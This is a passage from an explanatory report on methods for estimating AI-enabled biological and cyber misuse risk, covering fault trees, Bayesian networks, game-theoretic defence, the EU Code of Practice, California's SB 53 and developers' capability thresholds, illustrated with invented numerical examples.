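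Some researchers have tried to put probabilities on the claims in a safety case. If the case depends on ten independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, there is about a 90% chance that all ten are true. For 99% confidence in the whole argument, each claim has to be about 99.9% likely. Adding a necessary claim therefore makes a safety argument less certain, whereas adding an obstacle to an attack scenario makes the attack less likely to succeed. A 10% chance that the safety argument fails does not imply a 10% chance of catastrophe, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong.

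Safety cases suit decisions about whether to release a particular system, because they can bring together evidence that does not fit in a causal chain, such as compliance with a safety standard. They can also include a risk model, which a developer could use to support a claim that it has found and estimated the main dangers.

### Tabletop exercises

In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran a tabletop exercise with the Munich Security Conference. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes how 14 senior leaders and experts discussed a fictional pandemic in three rounds. In the scenario, a well-resourced extremist group had used AI tools for biology to engineer a virus, then released it. In the first round, 821 people had died and investigators suspected an attack. The second round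 was set a month later, when nearly 10,000 people had died and the authorities had identified the group. The last was set a year after that, with 60 million dead, and the participants turned to managing future risks.

Severance and colleagues concluded that existing security arrangements are not equipped for biological threats involving AI, and that governments need an official international forum to deal with them. They also called the scenario plausible, but the exercise could not test its plausibility because the attack had already succeeded when the first round began.

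The report's exact death toll, 60,206,021, was part of the exercise's fictional scenario, and the exercise gave no frequency for such an attack. If the attack had a one-in-a-million chance each year, the expected toll would be about 60 deaths a year, and at one in a thousand it would be about 60,000. A tabletop exercise is the better method for finding out who would have to act and what would stop them from acting. It can also suggest scenarios for an assessor to model. The attackers in this exercise were trained scientists in a well-funded group, which would put it outside Righetti's scenario of lone attackers.

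### Tools for taking a scenario apart

A fault tree uses AND and OR to connect the events that lead to the harm. To succeed in an attack, the invented group of four must make a weapon OR steal one, AND escape detection, AND release the agent effectively. An analyst can use the tree to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that produce the harm. This tree has two, one with making the weapon and one with stealing it. Both also include escaping detection and releasing the agent effectively, so a defence at either of those steps works however the group got its weapon.

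An event tree works forward from a starting event and branches at each success or failure. A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree to an event tree, with the causes of a central event on one side, its consequences on the other, and safeguards marked on both sides. For a biological attack, the release would be a sensible central event, because the defences before it, such as policing, are very different from those after it, such as vaccines.

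In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts take one part of a system at a time and work out how it could fail, why, and what would happen next. In a misuse assessment, the parts are usually safeguards. A filter might miss a harmful request, or a monitoring team might read an alert too late. In an extended version, analysts also rate each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and usually multiply the ratings to get a priority number. With each rating on a scale of 1 to 10, a catastrophic failure that is unlikely and easy to notice could score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, less than a moderate failure that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. This ranking may be useful to a developer with a long list of weak points, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Because analysts examine failures one at a time, they can also miss an attack that succeeds only if two safeguards fail together.

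STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback each controller receives, then looks for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an automated filter that approves a dangerous request while the human override is delayed. The filter may have followed its rules and the reviewers may have responded at their usual speed, so examining each separately might reveal nothing wrong. STPA is good at finding problems like this inside a company, but it produces no probabilities and is less useful for analyzing attackers' actions, which the company does not control.

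### One chain in three forms

An event tree, a Bayesian network and a risk matrix can all describe the same chain. Suppose that groups like the invented one acquire a harmful agent 0.1 times a year, which is half of their 0.2 attempts. From there, an event tree with the original success rates has four endings:

| Ending | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Production fails | 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.08 |
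| Production succeeds, but the police stop the group | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.01 |
| The group escapes detection, but the release fails | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.006 |
| The attack succeeds | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.004 |

If each success kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is again four deaths a year. The other endings help check the tree. It implies that police catch a group with a finished agent about once a century, so if they had caught five such groups in the past 20 years, the assessor would have to revise the tree.

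A Bayesian network represents each uncertain fact or event as a node, with arrows to the nodes it affects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Suppose that a quarter of the groups that acquire an agent are skilled. Skilled groups succeed at production 50% of the time and at release 52% of the time, compared with 10% and 20% for unskilled groups. Half of each kind escape detection. The network gives the same total of four deaths a year as the simple tree, but analysts can also use it to answer questions that the tree cannot. If the police learn that a group has succeeded at production, the chance that it is skilled rises from 25% to 62.5%, and its chance of an effective release, if nobody stops it, rises from 28% to 40%.

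If AI triples the unskilled groups' chance of production, to 30%, and changes nothing else, the overall chance of production rises to 35%. An assessor who changes only that number in the tree gets seven deaths a year. The network gives 5.5, because most of the extra groups that reach the release stage are unskilled and usually fail there. The tree's estimate of the deaths AI adds is 3 a year, twice the network's 1.5. An assessor could fix this by making skill the first branch of the tree, but a tree with many shared causes quickly becomes very large.

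The number of probabilities a Bayesian network needs also grows quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, also led by Jackson, to use a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit that would trigger a pause or an audit. The network covers defences as well as attackers' abilities and puts less emphasis on the details of any single attack. But a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it struggles to represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

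A banded matrix is the simplest of the three. Wisakanto and colleagues sort harm into six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and sort likelihood into ranges of odds. A scenario's cell in the matrix determines its risk level. They argue that for events without precedent, giving a range is more honest than giving a precise probability that nobody can justify. With invented bands whose upper limits are ten times their lower limits, the scenario without AI falls in the cell for a 0.1–1% chance a year and 500–5,000 deaths.

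| Method | Without AI | When AI helps unskilled groups with production |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree, changing only production | 4 deaths a year | 7 deaths a year |
| Bayesian network | 4 deaths a year | 5.5 deaths a year |
| Banded matrix | 0.1–1% a year, 500–5,000 deaths | The same cell |

The matrix does not show the increase at all. Its cell covers expected tolls from 0.5 to 50 deaths a year, so two scenarios with the same rating could differ a hundredfold, while a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would move a scenario into a higher band. But in biology, the event tree's 7 and the network's 5.5 are both far more precise than the evidence, so it may not matter much that the matrix gives them the same rating.

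According to Touzet and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest calculating likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. The formula has no separate term for the number of attempts. That is reasonable for rare attacks, but for phishing the probability of misuse is practically 100% whether there are a thousand attempts or a million. The procedure also favours the highest reasonable estimate when team members disagree. This protects against underestimating the risk, but an assessor should not compare the result directly with an average from a simulation.

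Bands are best for a quick survey of many dangers. Wisakanto and colleagues group the results into a report card by type of risk, because a single overall score would hide differences between the types.

### The Homeland Security assessments

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism assessment is the main precedent for a large numerical model of biological misuse. Its method came from nuclear safety, where the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use fault and event trees on a large scale to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. According to an interim report by a National Academies committee, the assessment's software calculated the "normalized risk" of 28 pathogens in terms of deaths, illness and direct economic costs. Normalised figures are good for ranking the pathogens, but they don't show how many deaths to expect.

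The department planned to update the assessment every two years and asked the National Academies committee to review the method. The assessment wasn't available in time for the committee's interim report, so the committee had to rely on briefings alone. In its final report in 2008, the committee warned that a pandemic started by terrorists could cause millions of casualties, far more than it expected from nuclear or chemical terrorism.

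Some of the committee's criticisms were about errors and needless detail in the 17-stage tree. Its most important objection was to the use of fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices, and this would have applied even to a short tree with no arithmetic errors. Terrorists can respond to stronger defences by attacking where defences are weaker, whereas reinforcing one reactor valve does not make a different valve more likely to stick.

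### Why blocking one route may help less than expected

In the earlier example of two routes, the expected toll was five deaths a year. Three came from attempts to make a weapon (0.15 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success), and two came from attempts to steal one (0.05 attempts a year, each with a 4% chance). If defenders make theft impossible, a model with fixed probabilities predicts that the toll will fall to three.

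But the groups that would have stolen a weapon still want one. If they all switch to making it, there are 0.2 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success, and the expected toll is four. The defence has prevented one death a year instead of two. In general,

reduction = f × H × (p_blocked − s × p_open)

where f is the number of attempts a year on the blocked route, H is the harm of a successful attack, p_blocked and p_open are the chances of success on the two routes, and s is the share of attackers who switch. A fixed-probability model assumes that s is zero. If half the attackers switch and the rest give up, the reduction is 0.05 × 1,000 × (0.04 − 0.5 × 0.02) = 1.5 deaths a year.

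If defenders block the making of weapons instead, the fixed model predicts a fall from five deaths a year to two. If everyone switched to theft and succeeded 4% of the time, deaths would rise to eight a year. This could happen only if the groups had been choosing badly, because a well-informed group that cared only about success would already have chosen theft. More likely, most groups that planned to make a weapon have no realistic way to steal one and would succeed less than 4% of the time. An assessor therefore needs to estimate how often the attackers who switch would succeed on the new route, because they may be quite unlike those already using it.

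The same calculation applies to safeguards on AI models. Suppose the best model would raise the invented group's chance of production from 20% to 40%, and a weaker model that anyone can download would raise it to 35%. If the group can switch, blocking its access to the best model lowers its chance by five percentage points rather than 20.

### The defence of fixed probabilities and the reply

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended event trees against the committee. They agreed that terrorists are intelligent and may adapt, and suggested game theory as one tool that might help. But they argued that a probability always depends on what the analyst knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and reactors. On this view, an analyst who expects terrorists to switch routes can include that in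 the probabilities. They also considered expected harm a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Other specialists, including Garrick, agreed that event trees were useful for terrorism. Even some who had reservations wanted to keep event trees and add other methods.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that an estimate can change the behaviour it predicts. Suppose a government ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and the attackers find out. If they avoid the top two because the government will be ready for those, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, they will choose the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Other attackers might know so little that they trust the government's judgement and pick whichever attack it considers most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then predict their choice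 just as well as the experts' ranking, because the attackers would follow either one.

These examples apply only if attackers see the assessment. That is more plausible for an AI risk assessment than for a secret government study, because AI developers publish some of their risk reports.

Brown and Cox give a better example, in which the assessment can stay secret. An attacker must choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defenders have the resources to cut the death toll of one plan to 100,000 or of each plan to 200,000. With no other information, they should expect plan B and use all their resources to defend against it.

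Now suppose that the attacker can do some research and find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and he goes ahead. Otherwise he falls back on A, which still has its 30% chance. Defending only B now saves an average of 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. Working out the expected deaths for each defence under three assumptions about the attacker's research shows how much depends on it:

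| Defence | No useful research | He can learn whether B would work | He can learn about both, and prefers A if both would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the defenders don't know which column they are in, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. Here that is the split, whose worst case is 144,000. But if the attacker can't do any useful research, the split leads to an extra 60,000 deaths on average. The choice of defence also depends on which columns the defenders thought to include.

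Ordinary probabilities can lead to the same choice. If only the first two columns are possible, splitting the defence gives the lower average toll whenever the second has a chance above 62.5%. So the simple analysis goes wrong by leaving out what the attacker might learn. Brown and Cox accept that an analyst could include this with a decision tree or game tree. Ezell and colleagues are therefore right that probabilities can describe an adaptive attacker, but the analyst has to model the attacker's choice explicitly. In a separate reply, Brown and Cox warn that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things that the analysts don't.

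They also conclude that better-informed attackers can mean less danger, because an attacker who learns that neither plan would work will not attack. The average number of attacks does fall, from one to 0.72. But without any defence, the chance of a *successful* attack rises from 60% to 72%, because the attacker no longer wastes effort on a plan that would have failed. This suggests that tests of single steps would miss one kind of uplift from AI. A model that only helped attackers tell good plans from bad ones could increase the risk without making any step easier.

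The department kept its method and refined it. It briefed the National Academies committee on improvements and changes to procedures for its 2008 assessment, though the committee had not seen a draft when it wrote its report. In 2011, Brown and Cox described the department as still using expected consequences. Event trees may still be useful for assessing bioterrorism risk. The department could have kept them for the steps where attackers might fail, and used a different kind of model for attackers' choices.

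### What decision trees and game theory add

A decision tree has chance nodes, where the outcome is uncertain, as in an event tree, and decision nodes, where somebody picks the branch they expect to serve them best. The analyst works backwards from the end of the tree, calculating how good each option looks to the attacker. The probability that attackers choose theft is then a result of the model, and it changes when the defences change.

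In a game-theoretic model, the defenders also make choices, knowing that the attackers will respond. Suppose that the defenders can lower the chances of success on the two earlier routes, 2% for making and 4% for theft, by a total of three percentage points. Under the fixed-probability model, they do best to take two points off making, which becomes impossible, and one off theft, because three-quarters of the attempts use making. If the attackers can see what the defenders have done and take the better route, the defenders do best to lower both chances to 1.5%, so that attackers gain nothing by switching.

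| Defence | Deaths a year if attackers keep to their old routes | Deaths a year if attackers take the better route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 |
| Two points off making, one off theft | 1.5 | 6 |
| Half a point off making, 2.5 off theft | 3 | 3 |

The fixed-probability plan would lead to 1.5 deaths a year if attackers don't adapt, but may lead to six if they do. The other plan would lead to three in either case, so it is a sensible choice for a defender who can't tell how adaptable the attackers are.

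To use a model like this, the analyst has to know what the attackers want, what options they see, what they believe about the defences and how carefully they choose. A state programme might come close to the ideal attacker of game theory, but a lone novice probably doesn't, and might choose a method because of something he read or because an earlier attacker used it. The record suggests that real groups change course when a route proves too hard, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it turned to chemical weapons, but nobody has the data to estimate how often would-be biological attackers switch. It seems best to calculate the result with no switching and with full switching, and to treat the range between them as part of the uncertainty.

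Jackson and colleagues raise the related problem that most current risk models cover one attack against one set of defences at a single point in time. An assessor could add responses over time, or use an agent-based model, which simulates many attackers and defenders who follow their own rules. Both approaches need more numbers than anyone has now. The less demanding alternative is to keep the model simple and replace it often, although workshop participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

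An assessor can avoid some of the difficulty by looking for defences that attackers cannot get around by switching routes. In the fault tree for the group of four, both routes included detection and release. A defence at either step should be more reliable than one that blocks a single way of getting a weapon, even if the estimates of how attackers choose are badly wrong.

### Choosing a method

Jackson and colleagues report a growing consensus at their workshop that the field will need several models rather than a single best one. Two models may give very different totals but rank two safeguards in the same order, which may be enough for someone choosing between those safeguards. When the rankings differ, as with the two defence plans above, the assumption that causes the difference deserves more attention than the totals.

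The level of detail in a risk assessment should depend on the decision it informs. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that runs from level 0, where the analyst only identifies a danger, to level 5, where the analyst produces a set of risk curves that also shows how much the experts disagree. A worst-case scenario is level 1 and a single best estimate is level 3. An official deciding whether a danger deserves any attention may need only level 1, but comparing a risk with a numerical limit usually requires level 4 or 5.

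| Method | Relation to scenarios | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantified scenario | – | Attempts, step probabilities, harm | Expected harm and its uncertainty | Scenarios nobody modelled | Comparing risks or safeguards |
| Capability threshold | Rival | Test results | Yes or no | Attackers, frequency, harm | Fast decisions and firm limits |
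| Safety case | Rival that can use scenarios as evidence | Claims and many kinds of evidence | An argument for safety | Routes that the argument never considers | Deciding whether to release a system |
| Tabletop exercise | Rival that can supply scenarios | A story and decision-makers | Gaps in plans and authority | Probability | Preparing a response |
| Risk bands | Rival to exact numbers only | Scenarios and broad judgements | A cell in a matrix | Changes within a band | Surveying many risks with little data |
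| Fault and event trees | Tool | Events and how they combine | Routes to harm, and the frequency of each ending | Attackers' choices, unless the analyst adds them | Setting out a causal chain |
| Failure mode analysis | Tool | A list of safeguards or other parts | Ranked weak points | Failures in combination | Reviewing individual safeguards |
| STPA | Tool | Who controls what, and with what feedback | Unsafe actions and delays | Probability and most of the attackers' work | Examining how a company runs its safeguards |
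| Bayesian network | Tool | Causes and conditional probabilities | Probabilities that change with new evidence | Feedback loops | Steps that share causes |
| Decision tree or game | Tool | Attackers' aims, options and beliefs | Likely choices and the best defence | Attackers who do not choose as the model assumes | Defences that attackers can see and avoid |

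## Checking an assessment and using it in decisions about AI models

Nobody can check the final number in a biological risk assessment by waiting to see what happens. In Righetti's model, the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic without AI is 0.15%. At that rate, the chance of 50 years without one is about 93%, but it would still be about 60% if the true annual chance were 1.0%. Each year without a deliberate epidemic favours the lower figure by a factor of only 0.9985 / 0.99, or about 1.009, so it would take about 270 such years to favour it by ten to one. A single deliberate epidemic would favour the higher figure by 6.7 to one, enough to cancel out about 220 years without one, but the assessment is meant to help prevent that epidemic.

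The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe discussed when an untested risk model is good enough to use, but they did not agree on a standard. They suggested several ways to check parts of a model.

### Testing the parts

A laboratory trial can test the estimate for a single step. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a trial's results with the model's estimates before adding the results to the model. Once an assessor has adjusted an estimate to fit a trial, that trial can no longer test it.

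Some tests are too easy for an estimate to pass. In the invented example, AI doubles the chance of production. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is consistent with that, but also with no effect or a fall by half. An assessor should therefore decide in advance which results would count against the estimate. If the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of ten, the total is too, even after a precise check on production.

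Cyberattacks are common enough for backtesting, in which an assessor runs a risk model on data from an earlier year and compares its output with what happened next. But damage estimates vary widely between sources. Anterola and colleagues take their figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime from a study with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. With a range that wide, a predicted 20% rise would be almost impossible to disprove. A single survey with the same questions every year would be a better source. Even then, a correct forecast of total losses wouldn't show that the risk model had estimated AI's share correctly, because incident records rarely show whether attackers used AI.

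Another check is to have two teams model the same scenario independently. They need the same definitions of the attacker and of success, but they shouldn't see each other's baseline figures. Suppose one team estimates 4 deaths a year and the other 40. If they swap inputs one at a time, they might find that the second team assumed five times as many attempts and twice the chance of production, but that their other inputs matched. The number of attempts would then account for most of the disagreement. Matching totals would give the teams more reason for confidence, but not much more if both had consulted the same experts.

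Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the results of several models, as weather forecasters do, and giving more weight to the models that predict best. Weather forecasters get new results every day, but deliberate epidemics provide almost no data for setting the weights. If two models put the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% and 1.0% and start with equal weight, 50 years without one shift the weights only to 61% and 39%, which lowers the average from 0.58% to 0.49%.

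The workshop also discussed checks that need no outside data. In a sensitivity analysis, the assessor varies one input across its plausible range and sees how much the total changes. Shapley values divide a change in the total among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could change. If different expert panels produce the same ranking of inputs, the model is stable, but it could still be wrong, because a model that leaves out a whole route to harm can pass both checks.

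### A record of assumptions

The workshop participants thought it more practical to keep track of a model's assumptions. For each one, the assessor records the evidence, a level of confidence and what would call it into question. For the invented group, part of the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the chance of production | A trial with older models | Low | A new trial reports, or a much stronger model comes out |
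| AI raises the number of attempts by half | Judgement | Very low | Police or developers find more plots than expected |
| AI does not help the group escape detection | None | Low | Investigators find a plot in which it did |
| The group cannot download an equally useful model | Test scores of downloadable models | Moderate | A downloadable model reaches the same score |

Participants did not agree on how often to update a model. Most thought that new evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule was not enough by itself. A schedule is still useful because new evidence can go unnoticed. Each row could have a date, perhaps six months ahead, when the assessor must review it even if nothing seems to have changed.

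Whoever checks an assessment also needs access to the evidence. Developers can see how people use their models, and governments hold most of the intelligence about attackers. An outside assessor may have access to neither source, and so may not find out that an assumption has failed.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include biological and cyber misuse. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Its safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

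Measure 2.2 requires developers who sign the Code to write "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk they identify. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate, but the Code sets no minimum. Under Commitment 3, which covers the analysis, Measure 3.3 requires a risk model that builds on the scenarios, and Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, a pair of ratings such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a single word such as "moderate". A developer can therefore comply without publishing or even calculating a numerical probability.

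Both measures call for methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code doesn't define the term, and specialists don't agree on what it means for risk modelling.

Under Measure 4.1, developers must define risk tiers for biological and cyber misuse in terms of what a model can do, and may add risk estimates to the definition. They also need a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that fail. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

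Two other requirements make an assessment easier to check later. Developers must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case that a model is safe. The last column of the assumptions table lists similar conditions. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. That forecast can be proved wrong within a year or two, unlike an estimate of the probability of an epidemic, so it would give the AI Office some evidence of how good a developer's judgement is.

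GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk. They use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their results. They also mostly assess ordinary public releases, and less consistently consider programmes that give vetted users special access. A scenario about state-backed scientists would have to cover these programmes, since the scientists may have the credentials to get in.

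### The state of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

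The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

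By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU has too little capacity to verify. This seems the more serious problem for scenario assessment, because an official can see that a developer has written a scenario but needs specialists to tell whether its probabilities are reasonable.

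### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. According to Anterola and colleagues, the law defines these as risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Jackson and colleagues' summary mentions only deaths, which would leave out an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 100.

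This cut-off is far below the 10,000 deaths that Righetti requires for an epidemic, so a developer that modelled only epidemics would miss many attacks the law covers. The definition also sets a minimum harm but no numerical probability. The invented group's attack, with 1,000 deaths, is large enough to count whether it would succeed once a century or once in a million years. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how likely an attack must be before it affects a release.

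### What developers publish

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 review by the research organisation METR, which found such thresholds in nine of 12 published policies. They also compared the cyber thresholds of three companies as of July 2026:

| Developer | What triggers the threshold | Defined by | States a baseline without AI |
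|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in serious cyberattacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm | Yes |
| OpenAI, "High" | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Capability | No |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Attacking well-defended targets in new ways with little or no human help | Capability | No |

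None of these thresholds includes a probability. Google DeepMind's comes closest to describing risk because it refers to expected harm, but it gives no figure for "severe". A model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because being able to automate an attack doesn't establish how much extra harm would follow. Anthropic's earlier policy left its cyber threshold undecided. The February 2026 version dropped the cyber category, although the company continued to test for cyber abilities.

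In biology, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is the closest of these companies' documents to a scenario assessment. Its threat model outlines a causal chain, but calculating an expected toll would also require a frequency and a probability for each step. OpenAI's document for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 reports that the model's capability reached High but not Critical.

Meta isn't in the comparison by Anterola and colleagues, and it hasn't signed the EU Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has therefore made no commitment under the Code to write scenarios or estimate probabilities. The AI Act's legal duties still apply to any developer whose model is advanced enough to be covered, and GovAI notes that the Commission uses the Code as a guide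 when judging other ways of complying.

### Comparing an estimate with a risk limit

The most direct way to use an estimate is to compare it with a limit set in advance. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a limit a risk threshold and describe how other industries use one. British rules on transporting dangerous substances, for example, treat an accident that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable if it would happen more than once in 10,000 years. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is once in a billion years.

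In the invented example, AI raises the frequency of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 0.004 to 0.012 a year. That increase of 0.008 is 80 times the British limit. The comparison is not quite fair, because that limit covers one activity in one country, while the group could be anywhere in the world. A limit has to have the same scope as the estimate it is compared with. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches, and later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million.

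The regulator also has to decide which number to compare with the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 deaths a year, and a simulation gives a 90% range of 1 to 40 with a long tail on the high side (a lognormal distribution). The median is about 6, the mean is about 12, and there is a 34% chance that the true figure is above 10. The AI model passes if the regulator uses the median but fails if it uses the mean. If the regulator hasn't chosen beforehand, the developer will prefer the median.

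Koessler and colleagues think that when AI worsens an existing danger, the limit should usually apply to the increase rather than the total. The increase should be absolute, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But it's unclear what the baseline should include. If each new model is compared with the one before, five releases that each add 3 deaths a year would all pass a limit of 3, despite adding 15 together. Developers could also excuse their own risks by pointing to their competitors' models, and each could then act recklessly because it expected the others to.

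Some developers' frameworks have clauses that let the developer consider how much risk its model adds to the risk others have already created. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories of the Code that they may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

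### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend that a developer first choose a risk limit, then use risk models to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that limit. The developer would base most decisions on this capability threshold, because it can test for the capability much more reliably than it can estimate the risk.

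The earlier example, in which experts used a laboratory benchmark to estimate the chance of production, shows how this would work. Suppose AI affects only the production step and the limit is 3 extra deaths a year.

| Hardest tasks the model solves | Chance of production | Extra deaths with 0.2 attempts a year | Extra deaths with 0.8 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 25% | 1 | 4 |
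| Hardest | 40% | 4 | 16 |

The developer would set the threshold at the hardest tasks if there were 0.2 attempts a year, and at moderate tasks if there were 0.8. The evidence on frequency can't distinguish between those rates, so the threshold depends on an unknown rate even though the benchmark score is precise.

This is a good reason for their view that risk limits should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A developer could also consider experts' broader judgement, the benefits of the model and ordinary principles of safe design, such as more than one layer of defence. When an estimate exceeds the limit, the developer doesn't automatically have to cancel the release. It could instead notify its board or the regulator, or test the model more thoroughly.

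The danger of such flexibility is that a developer can set aside any estimate it dislikes. A developer that does so should at least record why. Koessler and colleagues would rely more on risk limits if estimates improved. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set those limits, since the public bears the risk. Like their proposal, the EU Code requires capability thresholds and makes risk estimates optional. But it leaves out their first step, because it doesn't require a developer to state a numerical risk limit.

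### Choosing where to add a safeguard

An assessment can be more useful for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether a model is safe enough. The invented group's expected toll with AI was 12 deaths a year. The table compares three safeguards whose effects are also invented.

| Safeguard | Effect | Deaths a year | Deaths a year with ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 | 120 |
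| Restrictions on the AI model | Production falls from 40% to 25% | 7.5 | 75 |
| Stricter checks on supplies | Acquisition falls from 50% to 35% | 8.4 | 84 |
| Better policing | Escaping detection falls from 50% to 30% | 7.2 | 72 |

The ranking is the same in both columns because each safeguard removes a fixed share of the risk. But if the limit is 10 deaths a year, all three safeguards meet it in the first column and none does in the second. An official who doesn't know how often attacks are attempted can therefore choose the best safeguard, but can't say whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues similarly write that an estimate covering only some routes to harm may be enough for setting priorities, but that a regulator enforcing a limit may need a cautious upper estimate.

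The ranking can still change if a safeguard affects more than one factor. In the original example, AI also raised the number of attempts from 0.2 to 0.3 a year. If restricting the AI model removed three-quarters of that increase too, the expected toll would fall to about 5.6, and the restrictions would become the best of the three safeguards. Attackers who switch to a different AI model would raise the expected toll again.

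### A common minimum for all developers

Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that developers share a minimum standard, consisting of a threshold and an agreed way to measure whether a model has crossed it. Any company could set a stricter threshold for itself. Without a shared minimum, they argue, companies that adopt strict thresholds will come under pressure to match competitors with weaker or vaguer ones.

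Their method translates each company's wording into expected harm, using the same three factors as the working formula. It then multiplies the harm from AI by a factor for the kind of release. This factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service and lower for restricted access, and it can be higher for a downloadable model. Suppose a model would add 8 deaths a year with public access. It would add 2 with restricted access if that factor were 0.25, and 24 as a downloadable model if that factor were 3.

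This deals with one of the main weaknesses of capability thresholds, which treat all three releases alike. But using a single factor means assuming that restrictions reduce every attacker's contribution equally. Checking users' credentials might stop nearly all lone novices but hardly any state-backed scientists. The fuller version of the method allows a separate factor for each type of attack, but the authors describe its current values as their own illustrative assumptions.

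They think a common cyber threshold is achievable at the level of OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold, which describe roughly the same harm. In biology, they found too little evidence to estimate a number, so they use the method to identify what evidence is missing. Companies could still agree to run the same biological tests and report the results in the same format, which would address some of GovAI's concerns about comparability without requiring agreement on an expected number of deaths.

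### Developers' conflict of interest

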